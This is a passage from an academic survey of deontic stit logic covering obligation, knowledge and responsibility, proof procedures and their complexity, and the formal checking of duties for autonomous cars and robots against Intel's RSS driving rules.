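Horty solves the puzzles with action types, the labels that Horty and Pacuit added to stit. "Bet on heads" is the same type of action whether the coin is heads up or tails up, though it wins only in the first case. In this approach, A knowingly sees to it that p if the type of action A performs guarantees p at every moment A can't distinguish from the present one. Obligations depend on how the types compare across all those moments. So A has no duty to gamble in the €5 version, and no duty to win when not betting pays nothing.

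Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, reject the claim that a theory of knowledge, action and obligation needs these labels. The later paper by the same two authors accepts that Horty solves the puzzles but objects to the price:

- Horty's knowledge relation links whole moments instead of moment/history pairs. The ordinary operator K<sub>A</sub> therefore can't express that A knows which action it is performing, and he needs a separate operator for this.
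- Moments that an agent can't distinguish must offer the same types of action. Expressing this condition in the logic would take infinitely many axioms. Whether a finite list would be enough if formulas could mention the types directly is an open question.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen instead distinguish two meanings of "ought". The *objective* ought is the dominance ought. For the *subjective* ought, one option is at least as good as another only if its outcomes are at least as good at every moment the agent can't distinguish from the present one. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that p if every option that isn't worse than another by this comparison guarantees p at all those moments.

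| Payment for not betting | A objectively ought to | A subjectively ought to |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Gamble and win | No duty either way |
| €10 | End up with €10 | Not gamble |
| Nothing | Gamble and win | Gamble |

The last entry differs from the published analysis, in which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list not betting among A's subjectively best options. But by their definition, betting on heads dominates not betting, because it wins €10 if the coin is heads up and is otherwise no worse. A subjective duty to bet seems right when betting costs nothing. Their main conclusion still holds because either bet could lose, so A has no subjective duty to win.

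In this logic, agents always know their subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them, but they may be unaware of an objective duty or unable to fulfil it knowingly. For example, a doctor may have an objective duty to stop a patient's bleeding without knowing how. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think such a doctor should be excused.

The two approaches give the same results on the puzzles in all important respects, so the choice depends on other needs. The logic without action types has a complete set of axioms, which makes it easier to use in a theorem prover. However, the completeness proof works for models in which every history has two values, one for each ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen admit that this has no philosophical justification, although their solution to the puzzles doesn't depend on it. Action types remain useful for rules about particular manoeuvres.

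### Acting on beliefs

The subjective ought ignores how likely each possibility is. The anaesthetist can't completely rule out that her patient has eaten, so she has no subjective duty to give the drug or to withhold it, however reliable the chart seems. Objectively, she ought to withhold it. Neither ought captures the sense in which she did what she should have done.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* adds probabilities that represent what an agent believes. An agent has a belief-based duty to see to it that p if every option with the highest expected value guarantees p at all the moments the agent can't distinguish. Unlike with the belief-dependent norms for cars, nobody has to write "if the car believes" into each rule.

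In the example, giving the drug to a patient who has fasted is worth 1, withholding it is worth 0, and the patient's death is worth −1. Let q be the anaesthetist's probability that the patient has fasted. The expected value of giving the drug is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so she ought to give it if q is above one half. As with the crash at the junction, the threshold rises if the harm is worse. If death is worth −1,000, q has to be above about 99.9%.

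The logic can also express what the anaesthetist would have believed given different information. If she had learned that the patient had eaten, she would have been certain that the drug would kill the patient. So her mistake was about the meal, not the danger of the drug, which is part of the case for excusing her.

This logic conditions probabilities on the agent's own choice, which matters if that choice is evidence about a hidden fact. In Newcomb's problem, the agent subjectively ought to take both boxes but has a belief-based duty to take only the closed one. Anyone who uses both oughts has to decide which should guide the agent when they conflict.

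### The Miners' Puzzle

Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, but nobody knows which, and water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, one miner dies. Most people think the rescuers should block neither.

The miners puzzle has the same structure as the first coin puzzle, with nine guaranteed survivors in place of a guaranteed €5. Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in. Subjectively, they have no duty to choose any particular option, because none dominates the others.

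Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, solves the puzzle with Deontic Action Model Logic. Every possible world has a number for how desirable it is, here the number of survivors. An *action model* lists the agent's options and specifies which worlds remain possible after each. The agent ought to choose the option with the highest average over the worlds it still considers possible:

| Option | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Average |
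|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The case is puzzling partly because people also accept that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, and ought to block B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

Cignarale's logic has a conditional operator, "the agent ought to perform this action under the condition that p". Such a statement is true only if p holds after the action and the action is the best one given what the agent knows now, which the condition doesn't change. Blocking A isn't the best option, so "block A under the condition that the miners are in A" is false. The logic avoids the bad inference by rejecting conditional duties that most people would want to keep.

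One of the axioms also needs repair. It implies that if an action is possible but the agent has no duty to perform it given p, then the agent has a duty to perform it given ¬p. The rescuers could then have a duty to block shaft A given that the miners are not in it. Requiring the action to be the best available would fix the axiom.

Cignarale also considers a duty to share information. Alice must choose between two drugs. One almost always works but is useless for patients with a certain allergy, and the other works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether her patient has the allergy. The logic counts both possibilities as equally likely, so the first drug has an average of 50 and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient is allergic. If Alice knew too, she would be obliged to give the second drug, and Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell her.

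The conclusion that Bethany should speak is sensible, but it follows only from the condition, which mentions Alice's knowledge. From Bethany's point of view, speaking and staying silent both average 20, because the calculation gives equal weight to Alice's two drugs whatever Alice has learned. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities, which could express that Alice is more likely to choose the right drug once she knows about the allergy.

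### Three categories of responsibility

Knowledge also affects what an agent deserves after the event. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, defines responsibility as involvement in an outcome that warrants blame or praise under some system of norms. He uses three categories proposed by Broersen:

- *Causal responsibility*: the agent brought about the outcome.
- *Informational responsibility*: the agent did so knowingly.
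- *Motivational responsibility*: the agent did so knowingly and intentionally.

Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. I<sub>A</sub> p means that A has a present intention that p:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | [A cstit: p] ∧ ◇[A cstit: ¬p] | p ∧ ◇[A cstit: ¬p] |
| **Informational** | K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: p] ∧ ◇K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: ¬p] | p ∧ K<sub>A</sub>¬[A cstit: ¬p] ∧ ◇K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: ¬p] |
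| **Motivational** | K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: p] ∧ I<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: p] ∧ ◇K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: ¬p] | p ∧ K<sub>A</sub>¬[A cstit: ¬p] ∧ I<sub>A</sub>¬[A cstit: ¬p] ∧ ◇K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: ¬p] |

In words, the active formulas mean:

- Causal: A saw to it that p and could have prevented p.
- Informational: A knowingly saw to it that p and could have knowingly prevented p.
- Motivational: A knowingly and intentionally saw to it that p and could have knowingly prevented p.

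The passive formulas require that p happened and that A refrained from preventing it. For informational responsibility, A must have refrained knowingly, and for motivational responsibility, both knowingly and intentionally. The causal passive formula is the same as counterfactual responsibility.

Now let p be "the patient dies from the anaesthetic", and compare three anaesthetists who give the same drug to the same patient. The first trusts the mistaken chart. The second knows about the meal and doesn't want to give the drug, but gives in to a surgeon who insists on operating. The third knows about the meal and wants the patient to die.

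| | Trusts the chart | Gives in to the surgeon | Wants the patient dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw to the death and could have prevented it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did so knowingly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did so intentionally | No | No | Yes |
| Ought to have prevented the death | Objectively | Objectively and subjectively | Objectively and subjectively |
| Degree of blame | Low | Middle | High |

The duties in the fourth row affect blame separately. Ramírez Abarca ranks violating both kinds of duty as most serious, then violating only a subjective duty, then violating only an objective one. The anaesthetist who trusts the chart is therefore least to blame on both measures, because she has the lowest degree of responsibility and violated only an objective duty that she couldn't have known about.

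### Cases that the formulas get wrong

All six formulas require that the agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. Suppose a nurse poisons a patient who might have died that day anyway. She couldn't have guaranteed the patient's survival, so she isn't responsible for the death in any of the three categories. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this requirement makes the theory lenient towards blameworthy agents, but he keeps it because it simplifies the relation between the active and passive forms.

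An agent can also intend a result without being sure of bringing it about. Suppose a man finds a gun, doesn't know whether it is loaded, and pulls the trigger hoping to kill someone. The gun is loaded and the victim dies. He didn't know he was killing anyone, so he counts as only causally responsible, like the anaesthetist who trusted the chart. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) handles this case better. Its definition of motivational responsibility doesn't require knowledge, and one of its four degrees of blame and praise is for agents who act intentionally but don't know what they are bringing about. Its formulas also omit the requirement that the agent could have guaranteed a different outcome, so the nurse is no longer excused from responsibility. But an agent can then be responsible for something nobody could have changed, such as the rain.

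Another problem is that the formulas treat ignorance of a hidden fact differently from chance. Suppose an anaesthetic kills one patient in a hundred. If a hidden condition determines which patients die, the anaesthetist doesn't know that she is failing to prevent a death, since the drug is perfectly safe for most patients. She therefore isn't informationally responsible when a patient dies. If the deaths are pure chance, she knows that giving the drug never guarantees survival. When a patient dies, she is informationally responsible in the passive sense, because she could have withheld the drug. Yet the risk is the same in both cases, and so is what she could have told the patient about it.

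Intention raises a similar difficulty because, in this logic, agents intend whatever they know to be an unavoidable consequence of something else they intend. A driver who intends to start a noisy lorry, knowing that it will wake the neighbours, therefore intends to wake them, though many people would call this a foreseen side effect. This rule is also why the example has to describe the second anaesthetist as giving the drug *without wanting to*. If she intended to give it, knowing that it would kill, the logic would class her with the murderer.

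### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

Suppose the anaesthetist could have asked the patient about food but didn't bother. The formulas give the same result as before, because they depend on what she knew when she gave the drug, not on why she didn't know more.

One can deal with this by applying the same definitions to an earlier moment. If she knew she was leaving the question unanswered, and could have asked it, she is responsible for her ignorance in the informational sense. This approach requires formulas about later moments, and Ramírez Abarca lists operators for time among the extensions still to be made.

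The anaesthetist also needs a duty to ask at the earlier moment. Suppose asking has no downside, the patient answers truthfully, and she acts as well as possible afterwards. Using the original values, asking is worth q, because she gives the drug if the patient has fasted and withholds it otherwise. Not asking is worth 2q − 1 or 0, whichever is higher. Asking is therefore better unless she is already certain.

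If a normally reliable chart has made the doctor certain, she has no duty to ask, which fits the idea that her mistake was innocent. But a careless doctor who is certain for no good reason has no duty to ask either, because the probabilities represent only how confident an agent is, not whether that confidence is justified. Distinguishing the two doctors would require a standard for justified confidence or a rule that doctors must always ask.

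### What a machine knows and intends

*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) describes agents as goal-directed entities whose activity comes with mental states, and counts computer programs and robots as agents alongside people. This view leaves open how an investigator could, in practice, establish what a particular machine knew or intended.

Knowledge is easier to interpret for machines than intention. The models define knowledge using a relation between situations that the agent can't distinguish, and a machine can't distinguish two situations if it is in the same internal state in both. A car therefore knows that a cyclist is there if a cyclist is present in every possible situation that would produce its current state. An engineer who has the design can check this, at least in a simplified model.

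Whether a car "knows" about a cyclist depends on what counts as its internal state. If the state includes the raw camera image, the car may know about a cyclist that its software failed to recognise. If it includes only the software's output, and the detector occasionally reports a cyclist where there is none, the car never knows that a cyclist is present, and the investigator has to use probabilities. The software's output seems the better choice for assigning blame, since that is what the car can use to plan.

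Testing a machine's behaviour gives weaker evidence. If the car slows down when someone adds a cyclist to a simulation, it can evidently detect cyclists. If it doesn't slow down, it may have failed to detect the cyclist, or detected the cyclist but not taken it into account, which would be quite different failings in a human driver.

Intentions are harder to find in a design. A planner that searches for a route to an explicit goal could reasonably be said to intend that goal. A policy learned from rewards need not contain an explicit goal, and the reward function describes what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the policy pursues. An investigator could instead test for intention by changing the situation and observing what the machine does. If a delivery robot blocks a rival's path but takes the same route when the rival isn't there, blocking the rival was probably a side effect.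 But if the robot intended its route and knew that the route would block the rival, the blocking still counts as intended under the logic. An investigator who relied on such tests would therefore need a narrower definition of intention than the one in these models.

### Whether causation is enough

Given these difficulties, one could argue that a machine's responsibility should depend only on what it caused. Logs and simulations provide evidence about causes, and the anaesthetist's beliefs don't change the fact that the patient died. Excusing ignorance might also encourage manufacturers to build machines that know less.

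This is a reasonable position on who should pay for the damage. It is less helpful for deciding what to change afterwards, because the causal formula is true of cars that hit a cyclist for different reasons. A car that didn't detect the cyclist needs better sensors or object-recognition software. A car that detected the cyclist and kept going needs different priorities, and one that hit the cyclist as a means to something else has a much more serious fault.

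It also gives poor results when someone acts sensibly without knowing a crucial fact. The rescuers who block neither shaft are causally responsible for one death, since they could have saved all ten miners by blocking the right shaft. Rescuers who guess correctly are responsible for no deaths, although they risked ten lives to save one.

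## Proving what follows from a set of obligations

The definitions of duty and responsibility apply to a model, which lists every choice and its possible results. But a designer often has only some norms and a few facts, and wants to know what follows from them. A duty follows if it holds in every model where all the norms and facts are true. There are infinitely many such models, so no program can check them all one at a time.

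A proof system uses axioms and rules instead. It is *sound* if every formula it proves is valid, meaning true in all models, and *complete* if it proves every valid formula. Even if a system is both, a program that searches for a formula's proof by generating all possible proofs in order of length finds one if it exists but otherwise never stops. A logic is *decidable* if some program always stops and correctly reports whether a given formula is valid.

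A proof that a duty follows from a set of norms and facts is also a certificate, because a second, much simpler program can check each step without relying on the program that found the proof. If the duty does not follow, the certificate is a counter-model, in which the norms and facts are true but the duty is not.

### Laws of the dominance ought

From here on, [A]p is short for [A cstit: p], and ⊙<sub>A</sub> p is short for the dominance ought, ⊙[A cstit: p]. Yuko Murakami gave a sound and complete set of axioms for this ought. They include the usual laws for □ and cstit and the independence of agents. The main laws about duty can be stated like this:

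| Law | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⊙<sub>A</sub>(p → q) → (⊙<sub>A</sub> p → ⊙<sub>A</sub> q) | Duties combine as they do under axiom K |
| □p → ⊙<sub>A</sub> p | Whatever is settled is obligatory |
| ⊙<sub>A</sub> p → □⊙<sub>A</sub> p | A's duties don't depend on which choice it goes on to make |
| ⊙<sub>A</sub> p → ⊙<sub>A</sub>[A]p | If A ought to see to p, it ought to make a choice that guarantees p |
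| ⊙<sub>A</sub> p → ◇[A]p | A can see to whatever it ought to see to |

The second law produces the absurd duty to have a fence that is already permanent. The last law rules out dilemmas, since none of A's choices can guarantee both p and ¬p.

### A proof as a failed search for a counterexample

Axioms define a logic compactly, but they are hard to use in a program that searches for proofs because they give little guidance on where to start. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) start from the formula they want to prove and try to make it false. Their rules come from *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (Lyon, 2021).

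The method gives a label to each situation, meaning each way the moment could turn out. It doesn't need utilities, only a mark on the situations that belong to A's best choices. Take the last law in the table. To refute it, we need a model where A ought to see to it that p but none of A's choices guarantees p. The search goes as follows:

1. Every agent has at least one best choice, so there is a situation z in one of A's best choices.
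2. None of A's choices guarantees p, so [A]p is false at z.
3. The choice that contains z must therefore also contain a situation u where p is false.
4. Since z is in a best choice and u is in the same choice, u is in a best choice too.
5. A ought to see to it that p, so p is true throughout A's best choices, including at u.
6. Now p is both true and false at u, which is impossible.

The attempt fails, so the law is valid, and reversing the steps gives its proof. Each line of the proof is a *labelled sequent*. Its left side lists relations between situations, such as "z and u are in the same choice", and its right side lists labelled formulas, such as "u: p". The sequent means that if all the relations hold, at least one of the formulas is true.

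Some steps split the search into cases. If p ∧ q has to be false, then either p is false or q is false, and a proof has to reach a contradiction in both cases. But the search doesn't require inventing intermediate claims, because every formula it uses is part of the one it started with.

### Keeping the search finite

Step 3 introduced a new situation, and rules of this kind can keep introducing new ones forever. Lyon and van Berkel give the example ◇[A]p ∨ ◇[B]q, for two agents with at most two choices each. To refute it, every situation must share A's choice with a situation where p is false, and B's choice with one where q is false. If the search adds new situations to meet these conditions, the new situations must meet them too, so without a safeguard the search never ends, even though a single situation where p and q are both false is enough to refute the formula.

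The safeguard is a loop check, for which the program records which situation gave rise to which. If a new situation has exactly the same formulas and marks as any ancestor except the first situation, the program stops developing it and uses the ancestor in its place. A formula has finitely many parts, so there are only finitely many combinations of formulas and marks, and every line of descent must eventually repeat one.

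The rule for the independence of agents needs a separate restriction. It requires a situation for every combination of the agents' choices, and those situations could in turn require more. The program therefore applies the rule only to situations that the rule did not create, which Lyon and van Berkel prove is enough.

If no rule can add anything more and no contradiction has appeared, the remaining situations form a finite counter-model. Lyon and van Berkel prove that their algorithm always stops with either a proof or a counter-model. They point out that Negri and Pavlović's earlier procedure for stit without duties could run forever on the example above.

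### Checking duties and planned actions

In Lyon and van Berkel's main example, Yara has borrowed a hammer from Kai and promised to return it before noon. She can get to his house on time by walking. The question is whether she has a duty to walk.

The program tries to prove from the norms and facts that Yara ought to walk. It fails and returns a counter-model with four situations, each a separate choice for Yara. In the situation marked as best, she arrives before noon without walking. If we replace the assumption that walking is sufficient with the assumption that it is *necessary*, the program proves that Yara ought to walk.

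The same method also proves that a car has an irrelevant duty to wear down its brake pads, but an engineer can at least see from the proof which premise the duty comes from, which is more helpful than a list of duties alone.

*Compliance checking* determines whether an action the agent is considering would violate a duty. Lyon and van Berkel test whether the norms and facts imply a duty *not* to perform the action. Testing only whether the action is consistent with the norms would miss violations, because people can violate their duties. If Jade ought to cycle on the left and is considering cycling on the right, no contradiction arises. Yara's promise doesn't imply a duty not to drive, so driving complies.

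This verdict depends on how complete the facts are. Suppose roadworks would make Yara late if she drove. The program can prove that she ought not to drive if that fact is in the list, but otherwise it approves the drive. A missing fact can therefore make a violation look like compliance, and the certificate won't reveal the mistake, because the counter-model satisfies the incomplete list. A designer could check the counter-model for anything that couldn't happen in practice, such as a car that arrives on time through a closed road.

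A third test checks whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. Yara has also promised to collect a parcel for Lisa before the post office closes, and she can't do both errands. The program proves a contradiction from the two duties and this fact. This is an ordinary conflict of promises, but the dominance ought can't represent it. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the duty checker would now confirm any duty at all, including that Yara ought to walk and that she ought to drive. The test for joint fulfilment therefore has to come first. If it fails, the designer needs a logic that tolerates conflicts, such as one with ranked default rules.

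The certificates are meant for experts. Lyon and van Berkel note that the proofs may be longer than necessary and may include irrelevant premises. They leave implementing and evaluating a theorem prover to future work, so they report no running times.

### How hard the question is

Worst-case results give some idea of the cost. They concern *satisfiability*, the question of whether a formula is true in at least one model. This is the same problem as proof, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, studied groups, and Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, added time:

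| Logic | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Individual stit, one agent | NP-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| Individual stit, two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| Group stit, three or more agents | Undecidable | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| Individual stit with "next" as its only temporal operator | NEXPTIME-complete | Earlier work cited by Boudou and Lorini |
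| Individual stit with the operators of CTL* | Decidable | Boudou and Lorini |
| Group stit with the operators of CTL* | Undecidable | Boudou and Lorini |

The jump in complexity from one agent to two comes from the size of the models. With one agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most proportional to the square of the formula's length. With two or more, Balbiani and colleagues guarantee only a model with at most 2<sup>n</sup> situations for a formula of length n, which is about a trillion for 40 symbols. NEXPTIME-completeness means that no method can avoid this sort of growth in every case. Adding duties to the language can't make the problem easier. Defeasible deontic logic needs far less computation, but it doesn't represent agents' choices.

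Three cars choosing at the same moment show why groups are so much harder. Each outcome is a point in a cube, with one coordinate for each car's choice. Fixing A's choice leaves a flat slice of the cube, and fixing the choices of both A and B leaves a line along which only C's choice varies. The three pairs of cars give lines in three directions, and a language that can describe all of them can express S5³, an older logic already known to be undecidable. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that group stit is undecidable by translating S5³ into it in this way. They also show that no finite list of axioms, with the standard rules of proof, captures group stit.

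One remedy is to allow formulas about single agents only, but then nobody can write that A and B together saw to the crash. Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, suggests a compromise in which only certain sets of agents count as groups. If that collection is small enough in a suitable sense, the logic becomes decidable again and has a finite set of axioms. The restriction also makes philosophical sense, since a random set of agents doesn't obviously act as a group. For a fleet of delivery robots, a designer could count only the teams that share a task as groups. But an investigator could then no longer use the logic to look for an unexpected combination of robots that caused an accident.

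Adding time to the logic makes proof require more computation. Boudou and Lorini replace the tree of moments with a *concurrent game structure*, in which every agent picks an action in each state and the combined actions lead to a next state. Computer scientists already use such structures to model systems with several agents. The resulting language can express the actions that duties concern, such as "A sees to it that it eventually returns to its lane", and it is decidable when restricted to single agents. The decidability proof requires time to advance in separate steps. Because the language includes all of CTL*, testing a formula can take at least doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

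Some temporal logics have a complete set of axioms but no good method of searching for proofs. Lorini gives a complete set of axioms for T-STIT, which adds past and future tenses to individual stit. According to Lyon and van Berkel, it is still unknown whether various temporal logics that also include duties are decidable. This matters for machines because a duty such as returning to a lane after overtaking involves both time and obligation.

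### Hospital robots and machine-checked proofs

Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello (2005) made the first attempt to automate proofs about the dominance ought. In *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, they encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. In their example, two robots care for two hospital patients, one on life support and the other in need of expensive pain medication. Under a harsh utilitarian code, one robot would switch off the life support so that the patient's organs could save several other people, and the other would withhold the medication to save money. A more humane code forbids both actions.

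Suppose we prove that the humane code gives the first robot a duty to leave the life support on. This doesn't prove that the patient is safe, because in this logic a duty doesn't imply its fulfilment. To derive the patient's safety, we would have to add the premise that the robot does what it ought to do. The humane code can't establish that premise, which depends on the robot's software, sensors and hardware, so somebody has to check those separately.

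Lyon and van Berkel say the 2005 system checked proofs formally but had no search procedure guaranteed to stop and gave no explanation when a search failed.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2020) presents LogiKEy, a framework that translates deontic logics into higher-order logic instead of building a prover for each one. Higher-order logic can make general statements about properties as well as about things. In the translation, a formula becomes a property that worlds can have, and "it ought to be that p" becomes "every ideal world has the property p". Existing software for higher-order logic, such as the proof assistant Isabelle, can then search for proofs and counter-models.

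This makes it easy to test the same norms in different logics. An example from data protection law has the structure of Chisholm's story: data must be processed lawfully, unlawfully processed data must be erased, lawfully processed data must be kept, and someone has processed data unlawfully. The software derives the familiar contradiction in standard deontic logic, but the norms are consistent in Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation. Researchers have since used the framework for disputes about who owns a captured wild animal and for a paradox in population ethics.

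The flexibility comes from using higher-order logic, which is undecidable, so the software isn't guaranteed to find an answer. If it finds neither a proof nor a counter-model before it runs out of time, the designer still doesn't know whether the duty follows.

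## Checking whether a machine has the right obligations

A theorem prover starts from a list of norms, but an engineer often starts from a model of the machine that assigns a value to each course of events. Under the dominance ought, such a model implies duties whether or not anyone intended them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore divide the work between a system designer, who makes sure that the machine has the right obligations, and a control engineer, who then builds a controller that fulfils them. Even a perfect controller is useless if the obligations are wrong, so the designer needs a way to test which obligations a model implies.

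### From an automaton to a tree of choices

Engineers rarely draw trees of moments and histories. They usually describe a machine as an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use a version that they call a stit automaton. It has:

- states, with labels such as "on the highway"
- actions, each of which may lead to more than one next state
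- a weight on every arrow, which measures how good that step is
- an accumulation rule, which turns the endless series of weights along a run into a single value.

Unrolling the automaton produces a stit model, just as unrolling a Markov decision process does. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each action becomes a choice, and each infinite run becomes a history. The accumulation rule gives each history a value. To model several cars, an engineer combines their automata into one whose states record what every car is doing, and decides how to combine the automata's weights.

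The tree is infinite, so the program works on the automaton itself. To test whether a machine ought to see to it that p, it follows these steps:

1. For each action available at the start, build a copy of the automaton in which this is the only possible first action. If the machine returns to the starting state later, all its actions are available again.
2. Find the highest and lowest values that a run of each copy can have.
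3. Discard any action whose highest value is below the lowest value of another action. Treat the rest as optimal.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker to test whether p is true on every run of its copy. The machine has the duty if all the copies pass.

The model-checking time is at most proportional to 2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2<sup>|φ|</sup>). Here |T| is the number of states and arrows, σ is the largest number of arrows leaving any state, c is the time needed to find the extreme values, and |φ| is the length of the formula. Doubling the size of the automaton roughly doubles the model-checking time, but so does adding one symbol to the formula. This suits engineers, who tend to check short formulas against large models.

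Conditional duties take much longer to check. A fixed number of steps must be enough to determine whether the condition holds, and the program explores every branch up to that depth. With four arrows out of each state and a depth of ten, there are more than a million branches. The published procedure also contains an error. For each action, it takes the highest of the branches' worst values when it should take the lowest, so it can give a dangerous action a high value because one of its branches is safe.

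### Duties that the program misses

Step 3 doesn't quite match the definition of dominance, which compares two choices separately for each thing the other agents might do. The program compares the whole range of values that can follow each action.

The difference affects car B at the junction. Yielding is worth 6 or 10, depending on car A, and continuing is worth 6 or 0. Yielding dominates under the definition, so B ought to yield. But the best result of continuing is not below the worst result of yielding (both are 6), so the program keeps both actions and finds no duty to yield.

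Treating ties as dominance would fix this example, but not the case of the student whose examiner may be tough or easy. In that case the two ranges overlap, so the duty to study disappears.

Every action that the program discards is dominated, but it may also keep some dominated actions. So any duty it reports exists, but it can miss other duties. The permissions it reports are less reliable, because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count something as permitted if there is no duty to prevent it. If the program misses such a duty, it reports a permission that the machine doesn't have.

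### How to add up the weights

The choice of accumulation rule can reverse a duty. Suppose each weight is the number of seconds until a car would hit something if nothing changed. If the car stays in its lane, the weight is always 6. If it changes lanes, the weight is 2 for one step and 10 from then on.

| Accumulation rule | Value of staying | Value of changing lanes | The car ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
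| Plain sum | Infinite | Infinite | Do either |
| Lowest weight | 6 | 2 | Stay |
| Long-run average | 6 | 10 | Change lanes |
| Sum in which each step counts 0.4 times as much as the one before | 10 | 8.7 | Stay |
| Sum in which each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before | 60 | 92 | Change lanes |

The plain sum is useless here. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out, if all the weights are positive, every history has infinite value. Every future is then ideal, so the only remaining duties are to bring about what is already settled.

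The lowest weight seems a natural measure of safety, but it has to be calculated carefully. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stated that the best value an action can have under this rule is the largest weight on any arrow the machine can reach. That would make changing lanes worth 10, although the car can't reach the safe stretch without passing through the dangerous one. The 2021 version corrects the calculation.

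Under this rule, a machine's past can also change its present duties. Once a car has come within one second of a collision, no history through that moment can be worth more than 1. Keeping a gap of six seconds is then no better than keeping a gap of two, so the car no longer has a duty to keep the larger gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that under the long-run average and the discounted sum, the duties in a state don't depend on how the machine got there. An engineer who used the lowest weight would have to restart the calculation after each near miss.

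### Intel's driving rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the logic on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which comes from Intel's Mobileye division. Its proposers aim to eliminate accidents if every car follows six rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.
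6. You need not wait for ever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider rules 4 and 5 too vague to formalise. Their version of rule 2 reduces to "never cut in recklessly", which leaves "recklessly" still to be defined.

The obvious translation of rule 1 is that the car ought to see to it that it doesn't hit the car ahead. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rejected this because a collision might become unavoidable through no fault of the car, and nobody can build a controller for a duty that is impossible to fulfil. They wrote the rule as a duty to refrain instead:

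⊙[A cstit: ¬[A dstit: rear-end collision]]

If a collision is unavoidable, it happens whatever A chooses, so A doesn't deliberately see to it and fulfils this duty automatically.

The original reason for the change was mistaken. Under the dominance ought, an agent can see to whatever it ought to see to, so the plain duty lapses automatically when a collision becomes unavoidable. The 2021 version notes this and gives a better reason, which is that over a long journey a car can hardly ever guarantee now that it will never hit anyone, so the plain duty would rarely hold. The car can still fulfil the duty to refrain by leaving open at least one future without a collision.

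The duty to refrain from guaranteeing a collision is a very weak requirement. A car that follows two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed satisfies it, because the lorry might not brake. A designer who verified only this duty would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the car tailgates. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rely on a faster, lower-level controller to keep the car safe from moment to moment.

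### A duty to make others give way

Rule 3 goes wrong in a less obvious way. To take the right of way is to proceed when not everybody has given way, so the prohibition seems to be:

⊙[A cstit: ¬(A proceeds) ∨ everyone else gives way to A]

Now suppose A skids on a wet road and can't avoid proceeding. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to see to it that p or q, and p has become impossible, then it ought to see to it that q. A therefore ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, but A doesn't control whether they do.

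The replacement rule is meant to be more passive: A ought to see to it that, at all times, if it doesn't have the right of way, it doesn't proceed. But "if A doesn't have the right of way, it doesn't proceed" is equivalent to "A doesn't proceed or A has the right of way". The new rule only replaces "everyone gives way" with "A has the right of way", so during the skid the same theorem gives A a duty to see to it that it has the right of way.

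Both odd duties depend on the assumption that the rule still holds during the skid. If the designer derives duties from a model in which A can't make others give way, the rule no longer holds and neither odd duty follows. They arise when someone asserts the rule as a premise that holds at every moment, as people normally do with traffic rules.

A prohibition alone would also let every car wait forever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty for the group of cars to give someone the right of way. As with Rick and Morty's party invitations, the group's duty doesn't determine what any one member should do.

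The translation of Rule 6 depends heavily on the translator's judgment. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated it as an obligation for a car trying to change lanes to refrain from deliberately waiting for a perfect gap. In 2021, they translated it as a permission to refrain from such waiting. An overcautious car violates a duty only under the 2020 translation, yet they quote the same passage of the proposal in support of both.

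### Do the rules permit a car to facilitate accidents?

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's account of RSS, a car is responsible for avoiding accidents between itself and others, but not accidents between two other cars. They think this is too narrow. If A brakes repeatedly, B behind it may have to brake as well, and C may then run into B. They argue as follows, with p standing for "B and C collide":

1. If [A dstit: p] is true, A facilitates the collision.
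2. If [A dstit: ¬[A dstit: p]] is true, A refrains from facilitating it.
3. RSS permits A to refrain from refraining.
4. Refraining from refraining is the same as acting, so RSS permits A to facilitate the collision.

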